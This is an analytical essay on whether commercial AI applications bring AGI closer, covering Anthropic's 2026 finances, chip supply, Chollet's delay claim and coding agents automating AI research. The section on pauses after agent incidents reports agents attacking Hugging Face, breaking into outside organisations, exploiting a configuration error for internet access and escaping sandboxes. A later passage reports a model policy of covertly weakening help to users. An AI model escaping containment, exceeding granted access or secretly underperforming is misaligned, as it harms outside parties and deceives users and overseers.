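An AI system's skill at sorting insurance claims may not help it with contracts, but the fees an insurer pays for it can fund research into anything. Commercial demand also affects how much investors will put into frontier training and how many chips manufacturers make. But it can draw computing power and engineers away from research. François Chollet has argued that OpenAI, which makes the most popular AI product so far, set AGI back by years.

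### Why applications can improve the core technology

*General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?* (Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, 1995) models technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. In the model, one sector improves the core technology and many others adapt it to their own needs. Each kind of work makes the other more worthwhile. For example, better chips give engineers more reason to design new computers, which in turn give chip makers more reason to improve chips.

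A simplified version shows how the feedback adds up. Suppose that each extra dollar firms spend on applications leads developers to spend an extra a dollars on the core technology, and each extra dollar spent on the core technology leads firms to spend an extra b dollars on applications. If a government adds $1 million to application spending, the total rise in application spending, in millions, is

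1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 / (1 − ab),

and core spending rises by a / (1 − ab). With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, applications gain $1.25 million and the core technology gains $0.5 million.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also explained why this feedback is often too weak. A developer collects only part of the value that its model creates for an insurer, so it invests less than would be best for the two together. The insurer doesn't consider that its fees help pay for a better model that hospitals and law firms will also use.

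Commercial applications may fail to bring AGI closer for several reasons. If no money from an application reaches a frontier developer, and none seems likely to, the application does not help fund frontier research. If chips or researchers are scarce, it may use some that frontier research needed. Customers also pay for the improvements they want, which might be lower prices and fewer mistakes on forms rather than an ability to learn unfamiliar games.

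### One dollar of Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to calculate how much of that revenue was left after the costs of serving and finding customers.

| Share of each dollar of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 88 cents | 15 cents |
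| Partner fees and marketing | 10 cents | 19 cents |
| Left for R&D and other costs | 2 cents | 66 cents |

Anthropic spent more than those 66 cents. It had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, so R&D and other costs must have come to about 70 cents per dollar of revenue. If the estimate by Tom's Hardware is right, computing for training, research and internal use accounted for at least 36 of those 70 cents, and salaries and other expenses made up the rest.

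In early 2025, Anthropic had 2 cents left from each dollar of revenue, or about $20 million in total, while computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion. Investors therefore paid for nearly all of its research. By the first half of 2026, customers covered about 94% of R&D and other costs.

These figures also help to answer the objection that using chips to serve customers takes them away from research. If the whole 15 cents paid for chips, an hour of serving customers earned enough to rent the same chips for more than four hours of research. In the first half of 2025, an hour of serving customers would have paid for little more than a minute of research. Serving customers therefore became a much better way to fund research, as long as Anthropic could find more chips to rent.

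That condition matters because Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand for Claude has exceeded supply. The 15 cents may be so low partly because Anthropic couldn't get enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay. When it rented extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter, the ratio of its revenue to its compute spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research company Sacra.

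The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* links the third quarter's operating loss of $567 million to this short-term capacity. But Sacra notes that Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching donations. Those charges were larger than the whole loss, so customers were still paying for most of Anthropic's research.

### Investors and long contracts

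Investors supplied the money before customers did, largely because they expected customers to follow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Even unspent, that money lets the company sign contracts for far more computing than its current sales would pay for.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due before September 2027. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) estimates that the company's annual revenue would have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

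Investors couldn't support this growth on their own for long. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Two more years of fourfold growth would take the annual rate from about $40 billion to $640 billion. Anthropic's initial public offering in November could raise about $68.5 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That would cover less than six weeks of spending at the $640 billion rate. Some of the money may not reach the company, because existing shareholders are selling shares too.

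Investors can also change their minds quickly. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week of hearing some of its financial details, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The final share price was then above the range Anthropic had announced. Dario Amodei has said that a company in Anthropic's position could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold revenue growth in a year and got fivefold. Commercial success has allowed frontier developers to make bigger commitments, but a drop in demand could now force them to cut research much more sharply than if they had grown slowly.

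A lot of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion on computing from Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In effect, Google is supplying chips partly in return for shares. That gives Anthropic more computing than it could otherwise afford, but Google could have used some of those chips to train its own models.

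Partner fees take less money away from frontier research than they appear to. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale. Google is also a frontier developer, so part of the 19 cents in partner fees may still fund frontier research there.

### How applications affect the supply of chips

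Chip makers need time to build factories, so over a few months, more chips for one company mostly means fewer for another. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which trains the Grok models, under a deal worth up to $120.5 billion. If any of those chips would otherwise have trained Grok, moving them to Anthropic is not a gain for frontier research as a whole. But most of the world's AI compute isn't used for frontier R&D, so frontier developers can also get chips by outbidding companies that would have used them for something else.

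Over several years, demand for AI applications increases the supply of computing power. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a new company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip maker Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. Lenders agree to this because they expect Anthropic's customers to keep paying for applications, which lets Anthropic pay the rent.

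Video games had a similar effect decades earlier, without anyone intending it. Companies such as Nvidia designed graphics processors to draw game scenes, and gamers who wanted better graphics paid for years of improvement. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier that persuaded many researchers to take deep learning seriously. Without gamers, somebody else would have had to pay for fast parallel chips, and it's hard to see who would have done so at the same scale. Gaming chips are probably a better example of narrow work bringing AGI closer than any claims sorter.

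### Data and methods from applications

Applications can also supply data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 using requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. Hired reviewers wrote good answers to some of the requests and ranked the model's answers to others. The reviewers then preferred answers from a fine-tuned version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI learned from its customers' requests what people wanted a language model to do, which GPT-3 had not learned from pre-training on web pages.

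An insurer's claims are less likely to help in this way. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on data that business customers send through their APIs. Cursor's joint project with SpaceXAI was an exception. A developer can still learn from a customer's complaints, for example that its model misreads tables in scanned forms, but it would probably have heard the same complaint from another customer within weeks.

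A new method can be worth much more than data, because every developer can use it once it is public. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They tested it mainly on a narrow task, translation from English into German and French.

Translation researchers were already using attention, the transformer's central operation, so somebody else might have found an equally good design within a year or two. Bringing the design forward by even one year would be a huge contribution from a single project. But Vaswani's team was trying to invent a better network, and few application projects look for new methods. The insurer's engineers, for example, are applying a network that already exists. The transformer is therefore a poor guide to what an average application project contributes.

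### Paying a developer or running an open-weight model

At the earlier prices, our insurer could send its 3,000 claims a day to a closed model from Anthropic for about $2,700 a year. About 66 cents of each dollar, or $1,800 a year, would be left for R&D and other costs. Anthropic spent about $1,240 a second on compute in the third quarter, so that $1,800 would pay for about a second and a half of compute.

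If the insurer instead runs an open-weight model on its own machines, *a* is close to zero in the simplified model, although buying or renting chips still adds slightly to demand for them.

Widespread use of open-weight models can reduce frontier developers' income. Sacra argues that these models put pressure on Anthropic's business because application companies can customise them and control their costs. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Competition from open-weight models may explain some of the cuts, as may competition from OpenAI and cheaper ways of running Claude.

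Open-weight developers partly make up for this by publishing their methods. In a public 2024 paper, DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in several of the transfer experiments described earlier. A frontier developer that loses a customer to DeepSeek might still save some research time by reading DeepSeek's papers.

The largest customers also matter much more than the average one. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers accounted for 74% of its revenue over the year to September 2026, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, or roughly $230 each. The five largest customers alone supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would have far less to spend on research if a few large coding products had never existed, while losing a thousand small insurers would have a negligible effect.

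Some payments only move from one frontier developer to another. Spellbook, which makes software for lawyers, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Anthropic lost some revenue, but the shift probably made little difference to frontier research overall.

### Chollet's claim that OpenAI delayed AGI

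In June 2024 Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by several years, probably 5 to 10. He blamed OpenAI for ending the open publication of frontier research. He also thought its success had drawn nearly everyone into work on large language models, which had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for other ideas.

Some AI developers now publish less detail about their models. Google published the transformer architecture in full in 2017. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, architecture, training data and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. A developer that can't read about its rivals' failed experiments may waste months repeating them.

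But secrets haven't lasted long. OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a detailed account of the training. DeepSeek may have been unusually quick, and some secrets are surely harder to work out. Still, if secrets typically last only months, closed publication can account for only a small part of 5 to 10 years.

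Chollet's estimate is also of the net effect, so it has to account for ChatGPT's benefits as well as its harm. ChatGPT showed investors that people would pay for AI, and the money that followed bought most of the computing described above. Other approaches may also benefit from cheaper and more plentiful chips if they need a lot of computing. Agreeing with Chollet means believing that a smaller field with more open research and more varied ideas would have made faster progress than the much richer one we have.

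His later views make the claim harder to support. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of his ARC test, he called it a surprising and important jump in AI capabilities. In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he had shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. He might still think that AGI would have arrived already or very soon without the delay, but the progress that changed his mind came from the companies and the line of research he had blamed for it. Language models have since made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 too.

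Chollet still differs from the majority in some ways, however. In January 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that combines deep learning with program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that solves each new problem.

### Has AI research become narrower?

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020) tried to measure this kind of concentration in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They used the text of AI preprints to identify the topics that each one covered, and then calculated how diverse the topics were. One of their measures, Rao-Stirling diversity, can be written as

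D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on two topics, dᵢⱼ is how different those topics are, and the sum counts each pair of topics once. Diversity is high when research is spread evenly across topics that have little in common.

Suppose there are three topics: language networks, image networks and symbolic logic. The two kinds of network are fairly similar, with a distance of 0.2 between them, and logic is at a distance of 0.9 from each. If each topic has a third of the research, diversity (D) is 0.22. If each kind of network has 45% and logic has 10%, D falls to 0.12. A count of topics would still give three, but diversity has almost halved.

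Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving private companies was less diverse than academic research but was cited more. Companies tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

This supports part of Chollet's concern, but the study came out two years before ChatGPT, so the stagnation began before the burst of interest that Chollet blames. Deep learning's general success is a more likely cause than any one OpenAI product. Preprints are also an incomplete record of companies' work, since companies publish only some of it.

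More recently, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, showed how far people and computing had moved into companies. Almost 70% of new PhDs specialising in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how varied the research is. But if companies prefer a narrower range of methods, as Klinger and colleagues found, a shift of this size would narrow the whole field.

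Less diverse research delays AGI only if the neglected ideas were needed, and measuring diversity can't establish whether they were. If Sutton is right that scaled-up general methods work best, concentrating on them saves time. If Chollet is right that efficient learning needs something different, the field may be moving quickly towards a point where it has to go back and look for other ideas.

### Researchers who left language models

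Some researchers have acted on the belief that language models are a dead end. In *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, a June Associated Press report, O'Brien (2026) writes that Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying them when he gave up his doctorate at Brown University to start the company Overworld. "Now it's just applications," Castricato said of language model research. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris.

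Both work on world models, which learn how a physical or simulated environment behaves. LeCun says a world model lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its actions. A language model can describe how to pick up a coffee mug, but a robot has to predict what will happen to the mug when its fingers close.

Castricato's remark is hard to reconcile with the spending figures, since frontier developers spend billions of dollars on compute for experiments with language models. He may mean that those experiments only refine known methods. People outside the frontier developers may also think that only applications remain, because the rest of the work is expensive and secret.

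These departures are some evidence against the claim that language models have left no room for other approaches. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent researcher, also runs a company that builds world models, and investors are funding several others. Some of those investors have more money to risk because of the boom in language models. But a few new companies don't show that the balance between language models and other approaches is right, and we can't count the researchers who stayed with language models only because that was where the jobs were.

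World models also face commercial pressure. Li divides them into renderers, which make convincing pictures; simulators, which represent a physical space accurately enough for training; and planners, which decide what a robot should do. Renderers are the most commercially viable today, but they aren't reliable enough to teach robots much. Overworld makes video game scenes that players can walk through. Its sales could pay for more fundamental research, as language model sales did for Anthropic, or the company could spend its time making the scenes look better.

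### OpenAI's turn to business customers

OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, in 2026 because it needed to make sure its next frontier model had enough compute, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. She called the decision "a little heartbreaking" in an April interview with the Associated Press, which WTOP published.

This shows that applications compete with frontier training for chips, as the claim of delay requires, but also that a frontier developer may put the frontier model first. Anthropic has made a similar choice to some extent, by limiting how much its heaviest users can use Claude when it is short of computing power. If commercial pressure always decided how chips were used, both companies would have served those customers first and trained new models with whatever chips were left.

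OpenAI also had commercial reasons to move chips from Sora to the new model, which was both more general and easier to sell. Friar said that about 95% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users paid nothing, and OpenAI was dropping some consumer products to concentrate on business customers. Business customers' share of revenue had risen from about 20% in 2024 to 40%, and she expected it to reach half by the end of 2026. OpenAI intended the new model for "high-value professional work".

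Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described this feedback. Businesses wanted better reasoning and more reliable results, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to improve its core model. Customers who wanted funny videos gave it much less reason to do so.

Closing Sora may also have slowed research on world models. In 2024 OpenAI presented its video models as a promising route to general simulators of the physical world, which is close to what LeCun and Li are trying to build. Research can continue after a product closes, but large training runs are harder to justify without one. If world models are necessary for AGI, closing Sora, which gave the next language model more chips, could have delayed AGI slightly.

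Both OpenAI and Anthropic also started companies in May 2026 to help businesses use their models. This work resembles the insurer's project and could take engineers away from frontier research. But it mostly requires people who understand a client's old software and office routines, few of whom would otherwise be designing training methods.

Consulting firms do much of the same work. PwC has reportedly used Claude to shorten an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, and Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Anthropic has set aside an initial $100 million to train and support such partners, a little less than its average daily spending on compute in the third quarter. If this investment helps win a few customers who spend $10 million or more a year, it could increase the money available for research within a couple of years.

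### Pauses after agent incidents

Frontier developers also slowed their own work in 2026 for safety reasons. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier RL environments for several weeks that summer after its models broke into outside organisations during tests.

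OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after fixing the flaws and blocking internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and also stopped OpenAI's staff from running its frontier models internally, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

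An 11-day pause delays AGI by at most about 11 days, and probably by less, because researchers can still analyse old results and plan new experiments. The new restrictions could delay it more. If training without internet access makes every later experiment 2% slower, the loss over two years is about 15 days. But a short pause could bring AGI forward if it prevented a serious accident that would have led to a much longer stop.

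Long pauses are expensive for a company with fixed commitments. Anthropic has to pay $70 billion before September 2027, or about $2.1 billion every 11 days. Customers would still use some of that capacity during a pause in training, but the rest would earn nothing and produce no research. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own because it thinks a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. It also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI systems to help build their successors. The customers who now pay for most of its research therefore also give it a strong reason not to stop.

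## Coding tools as an application that feeds back into AI research

The insurer's claims sorter can help frontier research only indirectly, mainly through money or demand for chips, but a coding tool can also do some of the research. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex to other firms, and their own engineers use the same tools to write training software, run experiments and repair broken training runs. Few products help build the next model in this way. The sales matter too, although any popular product can bring in money. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 30-fold in the five quarters after it released Claude Code, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

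### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Four of them go on programming and six on choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. A tool that makes programming five times faster cuts the four weeks to 0.8, so the project takes 6.8 weeks. If a tool speeds up a share p of research time by a factor of s, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

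Here p is 0.4 and s is 5, so the overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.47. A tool that wrote all the code instantly would raise this only to 1.67, because the other six weeks would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A tool that made programming five times faster would double the pace of research only if programming took up at least 62.5% of the time.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice they will write more code when coding takes less effort, and some of it won't be very useful. They may also finish programming early, then wait for the same chips as everyone else. On the other hand, a tool that suggests better experiments could shorten the other six weeks as well.

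### Trials and company records

METR ran the best-known trial of AI coding tools in early 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks, yet believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because coding tools have changed so much, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys of self-reported productivity.

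In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. By then some developers didn't want to work without AI at all, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the estimate may leave out much of the gain.

The best evidence from inside a firm covers a much longer period. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it is merged into the main code.

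The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If one developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14 while those colleagues go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is 1.4 / 1.1, a gain of about 27%.

Output barely changed when the company announced its goal. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The company came close to its goal in the tenth month. With strict controls for other changes over time, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the usage they observed, and that it doubles output only after roughly nine months of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

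A merged pull request is also only a proxy for useful work. The number of requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company had to undo changes at the same rate as before, which is reassuring, but some problems in code take years to appear.

It's hard to say whether a frontier developer would gain more or less than this company. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. But the gain was larger in code projects started since 2022 and almost absent in old ones, and frontier developers have a lot of new code. They can also use their best models before anyone else.

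### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. According to an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

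Lines of code have become nearly useless as a measure of progress. If they measured research, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times faster from one quarter to the next, and nothing else in the evidence suggests that. This holds even if the two figures aren't comparable. One describes a typical engineer and the other an average, which a few people running hundreds of agents could pull up.

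In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By the bottleneck formula, a fourfold increase would require a tool that makes 94% of the work five times faster or does three quarters of it instantly. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

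Large time savings on particular jobs can be misleading too. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't free four years of anyone's time for research.

In September, Anthropic published a measure that covers research as well as code. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from almost nothing in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involves "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces under close human direction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). Anthropic used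 its own models to rate the tasks, and their ratings could be too generous. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, because it leaves out how long each task used to take and how long people spend checking the result.

Combining the shares with invented speeds can still give a rough idea of the total effect. The table assumes that the 90% includes the 26% and that both are shares of working time.

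| Kind of work | Share of time before | Assumed speed-up | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads | 26% | 10 times | 2.6% |
| Claude collaborates | 64% | 1.5 times | 42.7% |
| Little or no help from Claude | 10% | none | 10% |

The same research would take about 55% of the time, a total speed-up of 1.8 times. Most of the remaining time is in the middle row, so making Claude faster at the tasks it already leads would save very little. If Claude led everything it now only helps with, at the same tenfold speed, the total speed-up would rise to more than five times.

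OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in. Agents that need this much help can be very useful, but the name "automated research intern" suggests more independence than they have.

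A chart from OpenAI, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The steepest rise began in late July, which is when Willison guesses staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't measure research output. The writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and read them as flat. If he's right, the extra spending hadn't yet made the models noticeably better at that work.

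### Easy improvements and hard ones

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up.

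METR ran a similar test with much less room for improvement. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had already made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models started from a highly optimised version, could spend up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. METR estimated, very roughly, that a further 1% speed-up takes 16 hours of human work and costs about $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would speed up training by about 4%. People had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

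Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot quickly picks the lowest 60, leaving a person to pick 40 at the usual speed. The job takes 40% as long, so the robot seems to make picking 2.5 times faster. On a tree that people have already stripped of its lower apples, the same robot makes almost no difference. Anthropic's test is closer to the full tree, and the speedrun is closer to the stripped one.

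Some parts of frontier research still offer easy improvements, because every new model and type of chip comes with untidy code that no one has optimised. Anthropic told investors in November that moving its models to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but that Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. The core methods of pre-training may have fewer easy improvements left, since researchers have been working on them for years.

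Research also requires judgement about what to try. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and how to score the results. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

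In another test, Anthropic went back to 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for the next step without showing them what happened later. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Using only moments when the researcher had gone wrong favored the models. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

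Anthropic argues that great ideas such as the transformer are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are good at this kind of work. But experiments take up most of a frontier developer's R&D compute. If agents can prepare ten times as many experiments and there are chips for only twice as many, someone has to choose which ones to run, and a bad choice wastes time on chips when developers can't quickly buy more.

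### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Other writers use the term for any technology that helps to improve itself. By that looser standard it has long been happening, since people use metal tools to make better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, avoids the confusion by examining "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing.

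The economists derive the conditions for this from elasticities, which measure how much one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. A cruder version uses two numbers. Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research f times as productive, but the next doubling takes g times as much research because researchers have already found the easy ideas. Each doubling then takes g / f times as long as the one before. If g is 2 and f is 1.5, and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 16 and the third about 21. Progress slows in this example even though coding tools are speeding up research. If f is 2.5 instead, the doublings take 12 months, then about 10, then about 8.

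Even full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee the second case. Agents that replaced every researcher would still need chips for their experiments, and they too would run out of easy ideas.

Nobody has measured f and g well, and the recent record can't show what would happen if inputs stopped growing, because they have kept growing. The top score on Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady pace since late 2024, even though computing budgets grew rapidly and coding tools became far better. That is some evidence that the feedback is still weak. METR's time horizons better support the view that it is strong, since they have been doubling faster than before, but much of that acceleration may come from bigger budgets and new training methods.

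As recently as September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It reported this in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model. The finding is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, as the invented speeds in the table illustrate.

Anthropic sounded more worried in early November, when it warned in its amended prospectus, as quoted by Infobae, that it could imminently reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It based this warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, not on current models. It added that the data it uses to judge its pace arrive late, so it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The September finding could therefore already be out of date, although a prospectus also has to list risks that may never materialise.

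### Successors as a business aim

Anthropic is now presenting this feedback to investors as a reason to buy its shares. In a roadshow video that Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown says the company benefits from "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train an equally good model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that needed 100 units of computing needs only 25. Successive improvements multiply together, so multipliers of 4 and 1.5 give a combined multiplier of 6. Brown expects the company to find them faster as it approaches recursive self-improvement, when "Claude will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself".

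Mowshowitz, who read the original prospectus closely, calls this the core of Anthropic's business plan. In the amended version, Anthropic also says it doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build one frontier model after another with full autonomy and no meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering changes to its safety policy that would keep people in charge.

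Those two positions are hard to combine if people become the bottleneck. If human oversight takes 10% of research time and nothing speeds it up, research can become at most ten times faster, while a rival that halved its oversight could become up to twenty times faster. Anthropic has already found that human code review slows it down, and it now has Claude check proposed changes for bugs before they can be merged.

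### Whether other applications could do the same

In the bottleneck formula, p is zero for the insurer's sorter because sorting claims isn't part of building a frontier model. The total speed-up is therefore exactly 1, however fast or accurate the sorter becomes. A tool for reviewing contracts might save a frontier developer's lawyers some time when they lease a data centre. If that review accounted for a thousandth of the time it takes to develop a model, doing it instantly would save about 18 hours in two years. Software that helps engineers design AI chips could save more, because chips limit so much of the work, but few applications address such a large bottleneck.

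How much coding tools contribute to AI research depends on who uses them. The company that He and colleagues studied nearly doubled its pull requests, and the result was more customer-support software. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of the model's traffic, and dropped the policy after researchers objected. If that estimate was about right, very few customer requests had anything to do with building a frontier model.

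Most of the direct help therefore comes from frontier developers using their own tools. They would probably have built coding agents for themselves even without outside customers, but customers' money and bug reports made the agents better sooner. A start-up that builds another coding product can contribute in the same way, but its product directly speeds up frontier research only if a frontier developer uses it and doesn't already have something as good.

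Coding agents are also a poor example of narrow AI. Claude Code is a frontier model that can access files and run programs, and the same model can discuss contract law. Its success is good evidence that a general model can speed up AI research once it is good enough at programming. An engineer who wants to bring AGI closer can't infer from it that working on a narrow application, such as sorting claims, will help.

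## What experts and forecasting models say about timing

Surveys of experts and models of AI progress both give dates for AGI, but they rarely address how much narrow applications affect the timing. The models are more useful for that question because their builders have to specify which inputs speed up AI progress and by how much. We can then change those inputs and see how much the predicted date changes.

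### What the surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 24 researchers to report on the future of the field, and their report includes a chapter on AGI (AAAI, 2025). The panel also surveyed 475 people, as The Decoder reported. About 67% of them worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to Teun van der Weij's summary. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

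That answer doesn't imply a date for AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more idea, and expects it next year, would answer "very unlikely", and so would one who expects AGI in 2100. The panel thought current systems were poor at long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked humanlike memory for events. If those are the missing pieces, another claims sorter probably won't supply them, but the survey had no question about who would. It also closed before the most recent progress, including the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

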